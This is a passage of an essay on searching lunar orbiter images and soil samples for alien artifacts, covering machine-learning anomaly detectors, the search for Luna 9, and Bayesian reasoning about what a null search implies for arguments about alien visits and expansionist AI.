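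They also report that patches with human hardware score differently from other patches, with a probability of about 2 in 10^35 that the difference is due to chance. This is overwhelming evidence that the model responds to something about the hardware, but it doesn't mean that hardware ranks near the top. They give 0.468 as the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that are kept. A search that keeps three quarters of the hardware patches must therefore also keep at least 28 per cent of the others, which leaves more than a quarter of the archive to look through.

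Photographing the same area again under different light might reveal objects missed in the first image. It would also help rule out false detections, though more easily those caused by lighting than those caused by boulders, which stay in place just as an artifact would.

The same paper describes a false alarm. Enthusiasts had drawn attention to odd shapes in two craters, Plaskett and Paracelsus C. The shapes in Paracelsus C, on the far side, look angular and cast clear shadows. A 2016 paper by Mark Carlotto and colleagues had treated them as worth investigating. When Kelahan and colleagues gave the model images of both craters, it scored the shapes well above the average patch.

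Both have ordinary explanations. The Plaskett object is an outcrop of bedrock on a slope, and a track leading away from it shows where a boulder broke off and rolled downhill. The Paracelsus C shapes include two angular boulders, most likely left by an old impact. Vidal and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, also favoured a natural origin but were less certain. They suggested impact fracturing, debris or solidified melt, and warned that people readily see walls and faces in random terrain.

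Kelahan and colleagues count the two detections as successes because they were testing whether the model could detect unusual ground. They do not report how many other patches in the same images scored as high. The scores were correct, but they did not indicate whether a flagged feature was artificial. A person had to determine that by looking at the surroundings, such as the boulder track at Plaskett. Millions of flagged patches would need similar inspection, and few would have such a clear clue nearby.

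### The search for Luna 9

Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon on 3 February 1966. Just above the surface, its landing stage ejected a 100-kilogram capsule, which bounced on airbags, came to rest and opened four panels. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* published its coordinates, but they could have been wrong by tens of kilometres. According to Scientific American's *Space archaeologists may have found a long-lost Soviet lander on the moon*, this left a search area about 100 kilometres across. That is less than 1/4,000 of the Moon's surface.

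People searched this small area repeatedly after the orbiter's pictures became available in 2009. The planetary scientist Jeff Plescia looked for a halo where the engine might have blown dust away, and found nothing. Vitaly Egorov, a Russian science communicator, had found the lost Mars 3 lander in 2013 by examining images by eye, but the same method failed on the Moon. His Mars search covered a strip of 24 by 5 kilometres at a quarter of a metre per pixel. Most of the images around Luna 9 were no better than one metre per pixel, and Smithsonian Magazine gives the capsule's width as about two feet.

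Two proposed sites for Luna 9 then appeared within weeks of each other. In January 2026 Lewis Pinault, Ian Crawford and Hajime Yano published a possible location found with a detector called YOLO-ETA, which grew out of a model that Pinault and colleagues had built to distinguish microscopic grains from space from human-made contamination. Kuthunur (2026) reports in *AI helps find new clues in the 60-year search for Luna 9* that the team trained the detector on pictures of Apollo sites. It then located the Apollo 17 lander in images outside its training set, taken from other angles and in different light. It also found the Soviet lander Luna 16, although its training had included no images of that site.

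The detector flagged one main object and several smaller ones, less than 200 metres apart, about five kilometres from the coordinates *Pravda* published for Luna 9. They might be the capsule and the parts it shed. The same features showed up in different lighting, so they are probably real objects and not shadows, but they could still be rocks. The researchers had set the detector to report doubtful cases rather than risk missing something, and at least one piece of supposed hardware turned out to be a rock.

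Working with volunteers from his blog's audience, Egorov matched two distant hills, some boulders and a streak of impact debris in the capsule's own 1966 panoramas with the orbiter's maps, and drew lines of sight back from them. The lines met about 25 kilometres from the *Pravda* coordinates and nearly 30 from the other team's site, so he and the other team cannot both be right. Egorov told Scientific American that only pixels are visible at his site and that the one he picked may not be the lander.

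India's Chandrayaan-2 orbiter was due to photograph the area in March 2026 at about a quarter of a metre per pixel, which might be sharp enough to show the petals. No result appears to have been published, and it is not clear whether the orbiter took the pictures. Neither site has been confirmed as Luna 9's location, 60 years after it landed.

No suitable pictures existed for the first 43 of those years, and the capsule is far smaller than the domes and solar arrays that Davies and Wagner hoped to see. Luna 9 is therefore a poor guide to the chance of missing something large. It is discouraging for finding a probe a metre or so wide, though, because the searchers knew what the capsule looked like, roughly where it was and what it had photographed from the ground. Nobody looking for an alien probe would know any of these things.

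### Finding the familiar and finding the odd

A detector trained on Apollo sites has examples of what to look for, so it can filter out much of the geology that fills the top of the autoencoder's ranking. But those examples are all human-made, and the detector could miss an alien machine that looks nothing like a lunar lander. It may also depend on short-lived evidence such as disturbed soil. Pinault told Kuthunur that the model could be picking up combinations of soil disturbance, shadows and the layout of hardware, and acknowledged that the researchers do not fully understand what it responds to.

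The autoencoder doesn't require anyone to guess what aliens build. But it picks out rare features whether or not they are artificial, and most rare features on the Moon are natural. An old artifact covered in dust might not even look unusual.

The available tests probably overstate how well both methods would find older, dustier objects, because all the human hardware on the Moon is less than 70 years old. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) assume that a bare aluminium object reflects 85 per cent of light, against about 7 per cent for the dark lunar plains. A coat of dust would remove most of that contrast. The tests are less informative about big structures, because there is nothing artificial the size of a habitat dome to try a detector on. Sheikh and colleagues put the largest human objects on any other world, the Apollo landing modules, at about four metres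 in scale. The autoencoder did best on natural features about as wide as its patches, so a structure 30 metres across might score much higher than Surveyor 3 did, at least if it had sharp edges.

### How much has been searched

Haqq-Misra, Ashtari and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* that a search of the Solar System should begin by ruling out structures more than ten metres across, which requires images at three metres per pixel or finer. NAC images normally meet that standard easily, even where they are coarser than the half-metre resolution often quoted for the whole Moon.

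Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Valentin Bickel, later one of the autoencoder's designers, and others used AI to search two million of the orbiter's images for rockfalls. Their program looked only for boulders with tracks behind them, so the study is not evidence that artifacts are absent, but it does show that scanning the whole archive is practical.

Kelahan and colleagues plan a global map that would rank unusual places across the Moon, including geological features and any missing human spacecraft. They suggest training further models on patches of different sizes and combining the results, which should improve the chances of finding small objects. Someone would then have to examine the flagged places. The group has not published an estimate of how many there would be or how long checking them would take.

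## What finding nothing would show

Suppose people complete a global map of odd places on the Moon, check every one, and find only rock or human hardware. How confident they should then be that the Moon has no alien artifacts depends on the prior odds (the odds before the search that artifacts are absent) and the search's completeness (the chance that it would have found an artifact if there was one).

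### From a search to a probability

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, derived the relation from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Artifacts are either present in a region or absent from it, and a search has found none. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(present | null) = P(null | present) P(present) / [P(null | present) P(present) + P(null | absent) P(absent)].

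If there are no artifacts, the search is bound to find none, so P(null | absent) is 1. If there are some, the search misses them with probability 1 − f, where f is its completeness. Write T for the prior odds, P(absent)/P(present), and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by P(present). This leaves

P(present | null) = (1 − f)/(T + 1 − f),

so the probability of absence is

P(absent | null) = T/(T + 1 − f).

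A null result multiplies the odds on absence by 1/(1 − f), where f is the completeness of the search. A completeness of 0.5 doubles the odds, and a completeness of 0.9 multiplies them by ten. The probability of absence stays at its starting value, T/(T + 1), if the search had no chance of success (f = 0), and rises to 1 if the search was perfect (f = 1).

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu considered probes one to ten metres across. They define f as the share of a region examined finely enough to show such a probe, and set it to zero where the images are too coarse. For the Moon, they put f at 0.5 or less. Starting from even odds, they give the probability of absence as about 0.65 at most, though the formula gives 0.67. For Earth, f is between 0.7 and 1, and the probability is at least about 0.75. For Mars, f is at most 0.1, and the probability stays close to 0.5. For the asteroid belt and the regions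 beyond it, f is 0.001 or less.

The lunar figure is generous because it counts ground as searched once a camera has photographed it. Most of the orbiter's photographs have yet to be inspected, and those add nothing to f. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu also warn that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look alike in the orbiter's images. They suggest checking maps of surface temperature and minerals for spots that differ from their surroundings, but a dead machine covered in dust might not stand out on either kind of map.

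### One probe or a hundred

Because of the boulder problem, the completeness of a search depends on more than how much of the Moon it covers. To illustrate, let f be the product of three numbers: the share of the Moon that people have inspected, the chance that they would recognise a visible artifact, and the chance that the artifact is still visible. The figures that follow are assumed rather than measured.

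If the whole Moon has been properly inspected, coverage is 1.0. Suppose the chance of recognition is 0.3, which is probably optimistic for a small object. The chance of still being visible would be 0.1 for a structure that stays above ground for 450 million years and could have arrived at any time in the Moon's 4.5-billion-year history. Multiplying the three gives f = 0.03, so finding nothing on the entire Moon would raise the probability of absence from 0.5 to 1/1.97, or about 0.51. For a metre-high probe that stays visible for only 45 million years, f falls to 0.003 and the probability rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

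If the alternative to an empty Moon is instead a Moon with 100 artifacts, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of being found, the chance of missing them all is 0.97 to the power 100, or about 0.05. Finding nothing then raises the probability of absence to about 0.95. A null result is therefore strong evidence against many visible objects but very weak evidence against a single probe.

The result depends heavily on whether the objects' chances of being found are independent. If one expedition left all 100 objects, they are all the same age. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the visit was so long ago that they have all disappeared. The chance of missing them all is then at least 0.9, however many there were, and the probability of absence is at most 0.53. The higher figure applies to visits spread over many different times.

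Finding nothing on the Moon would be weaker evidence against visits in general than against visits to the Moon. Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, consider an experimenter who asks whether something ever happens on any world. The experimenter gives even odds to "never" and "sometimes", and if the answer is "sometimes", treats every possible share of worlds as equally likely. A perfect search of one world that finds nothing only halves the odds of "sometimes", because that world may just be one where it didn't happen. Cutting the odds tenfold, a common threshold for strong evidence, takes nine perfect searches that find nothing. A search of the Moon would cover only one world and would be far from perfect.

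### Visitors who hide

A believer in alien visitors can explain any null result by supposing that the visitors hid. In the best-known version of this idea, the zoo hypothesis that John Ball proposed in 1973, aliens know about Earth and deliberately keep out of sight. Kipping and Wright regard this as a basic difficulty for any experiment that looks directly for aliens. If aliens can evade any search, no observation can be evidence against a visit.

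Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu reply by dividing the zoo hypothesis in two. In the untestable version, an advanced civilization deliberately hides itself, perhaps by surrounding us with a simulated empty sky. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu accept that this could be true but leave it out of their analysis because no observation could test it. In the testable version, small probes that no one is hiding have gone unnoticed because people have not looked closely enough. Each new area inspected in enough detail makes this version slightly more or less likely.

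Under this reply, the search is still useful, but it tests a narrower claim. Finding nothing can support the claim that no unconcealed artifact above a certain size lies on the Moon's surface. It cannot establish the strict claim that no one has visited, because visitors could have hidden, left nothing or never gone to the Moon.

In *A Drake Equation for Alien Artifacts* (2021), the physicist James Benford argues that narrow claims about artifacts have an advantage. They are falsifiable, meaning that observation could prove them wrong, as long as they specify a region and a resolution. For example, anyone can check the claim that an Earth Trojan, an asteroid that shares Earth's orbit, has no artificial object larger than one metre on its surface by observing it in that much detail. Radio searches have no such endpoint. A search that detects nothing from any star within 100 light-years leaves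 more distant stars unchecked, and it could have missed a signal that was too faint, at another frequency, or sent when nobody was listening.

Benford is right that such a claim can be tested, but imaging a surface at one-metre resolution does not guarantee that we would recognise what is on it. The test is also much easier on a small asteroid that a spacecraft can inspect closely than on the Moon's 38 million square kilometres. Benford goes too far in writing that if the proposed imaging, radar, listening and spacecraft visits find nothing, the idea of alien artifacts is "disproven for the near-Earth region". By the standard of the Trojan example, such a result would apply only to objects above the stated size on the surfaces inspected. Benford also assumes that a dead probe on the Moon could remain detectable for as long as Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life, which the article puts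 at 650 million to 2.5 billion years. The burial rates make that unlikely for small objects.

### Dust from other stars

Visitors trying to hide might not be able to hide everything. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that any spacefaring civilization produces debris, and that aliens who kept Earth in quarantine might be unable to stop microscopic pieces of that debris from drifting in from other stars. A search could find such grains even if no one had ever come here.

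Pinault and colleagues, who include Crawford, have calculated that finding no artificial grains in a cubic metre of lunar soil would rule out Sun-like stars typically shedding more than about 0.1 Earth masses of lasting artificial dust over ten billion years.

1. Some civilizations surround their stars with swarms of orbiting machines. When a swarm falls into disrepair, its parts collide and grind each other down, and starlight pushes the fine dust out into interstellar space. The researchers count only stars that are bright enough to expel grains of the right size and live long enough for a civilization to evolve. These are about 1 per cent of all stars.
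2. The grains are about 0.3 micrometres in radius and drift between the stars for around 100 million years. If each eligible star sheds the limiting mass, there is roughly one suitable grain in every cube of space 460 kilometres on a side.
3. Impacts faster than about five kilometres per second melt or vaporise most grains. The pressure of sunlight slows a few of them enough to land more gently, from about 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000 depending on how fast they approach the Solar System. The calculation uses a value near the bottom of that range.
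4. Impacts on the Moon have mixed the soil to a depth of about a metre. A column one metre deep and one square metre in area therefore holds roughly what has landed on it over 3.5 billion years, which comes to about three grains.
5. When the expected number is three, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. A null result would therefore exclude any larger output with 95 per cent confidence.

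The calculation assumes that every grain that lands gently is still recognisable and that the search finds it, which Pinault and colleagues call an optimistic reference case. If only one grain in ten survived and was recognised, the limit would weaken to nearly a whole Earth mass. Some of their other assumptions are cautious, such as that only 1 per cent of stars could contribute dust. If all stars could, the limit would be 100 times stronger. The dust might also stay in clouds around the stars that produced it. In that case, if fewer than about one in 10,000 eligible stars ever released any, the Solar System may never have passed through a cloud, and examining more soil would not help.

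This limit is also only a forecast. The Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of material, equivalent to a quarter to a third of a cubic metre of loose soil, and present laboratories cannot examine a whole cubic metre grain by grain.

Even a successful search would constrain only industry on an enormous scale. Humanity has sent a few thousand kilograms of spacecraft out of the Solar System, roughly 100 kilograms a year, and at that rate would need 6 × 10²¹ years to send out 0.1 Earth masses. Crawford's idea therefore tests the zoo hypothesis only if the hidden civilizations, or others like them, have broken up planet-sized bodies. The dust would be most useful for detecting swarms that did not last, because infrared surveys look for the waste heat of intact ones. If a typical swarm survives for only a few thousand years, the surveys so far are consistent with nearly every star having had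 one at some point.

Visitors who deliberately scattered grains on the Moon would need much less material to leave a detectable trace. If micrometre-sized grains were spread evenly over the surface, finding none in a cubic metre of soil would limit deliveries to about 0.4 kilograms per billion years. If the grains were all in one patch of 100 square kilometres, a few milligrams would be enough for someone sampling inside the patch to find them. But someone choosing sites at random would need to sample about 380,000 places to have a good chance of hitting the patch, so, as with the photographs, finding nothing would do little to rule out a single small deposit.

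### What it would mean for the arguments about AI

The Solar System is untouched, which already rules out a takeover, so a null result from the Moon would add almost nothing to arguments that assume only that no takeover has happened, including Hanson's Great Filter. A null result from the grain search would be some evidence about other stars, because an AI that dismantled planets there might eventually shed enough dust for the search to detect. It would not be evidence against an AI that kept its machines in good repair.

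The photographs bear on quiet or brief visits, and here the result depends heavily on completeness. In the earlier example, a thousand civilizations each had a one per cent chance of expanding as far as the Sun, and the probability that nobody had arrived was about 1 in 23,000. But a search can show only that nobody has found anything. If each arrival left one artifact, and the search would find each one with probability f, the probability of finding nothing is

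(1 − f[dx + (1 − d)y])^N,

where N is again the number of civilizations, d the share that AI destroys, and x and y the chances of expansion with and without that destruction. With the illustrative f of 0.03, this comes to 0.74. Searchers would probably find nothing even though about ten probes had come.

The same correction applies to Garrett's proposal that AI destroys its makers and never expands. In the earlier comparison, an empty Solar System favoured it by a factor of about 3,000, but a lunar search that finds nothing would favour it by only about 1.3.

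The orbiter can hardly test Ivliev's argument about quiet expansion. Ivliev lists four possible reasons why nobody has found an alien probe: no sufficiently advanced civilization arose near enough, such civilizations spread more thinly than expected, their probes are too small or faint for us to detect, or some universal restraint keeps them away. Ivliev prefers the first because it does not require secrecy or coordination among many civilizations, but neither does the third. If Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe were a cube about as dense as water, it would be roughly 22 centimetres wide, less than half the width of a pixel in the orbiter's sharpest images. By Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's rule, f is then zero and the search leaves the odds unchanged. The images could reveal only something larger that the probe had built or dug.

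Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, infers from the lack of evidence for probes that no alien civilization has passed within about 100 light-years of Earth in the past few billion years. The paper considers civilizations that do everything their technology allows to make contact. They would have had good reason to send something conspicuous and durable, most plausibly into orbit around Earth, so the inference is reasonable for them. It does not apply to an AI that sends small probes and has no wish to be noticed.

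Finding an artifact would change the odds that someone has visited much more than finding nothing would, if people could establish what it was. Kipping and Wright show that the odds in favour of aliens can reach 100 to 1 after a find only if the prior probability that an undiscovered natural process could explain it is below 1 in 101. An angular shape in a photograph would not meet that standard, but a manufactured part examined in a laboratory might, once investigators had ruled out a human origin.

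A confirmed probe would refute both "nothing known" and "no visit", but "no takeover" would still be true. The argument that expansionist AI must be rare because no probe has reached us would fail, but the argument from the absence of an all-consuming AI would still hold. The silence would also be much harder to explain by supposing that life or intelligence almost never arises. At least one other civilization would have crossed interstellar space without taking over what it reached, either by choice or because something stopped it. If something stopped it, more of the Great Filter might lie ahead of us. A single artificial grain that had drifted here would be evidence that technology had existed elsewhere, but not that anyone had sent the grain here.

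Neither discovery would necessarily be evidence of how often AI destroys its makers. A dead probe could have come from living beings, from machines working for them, or from machines that had replaced them, and the wreck might not show which.
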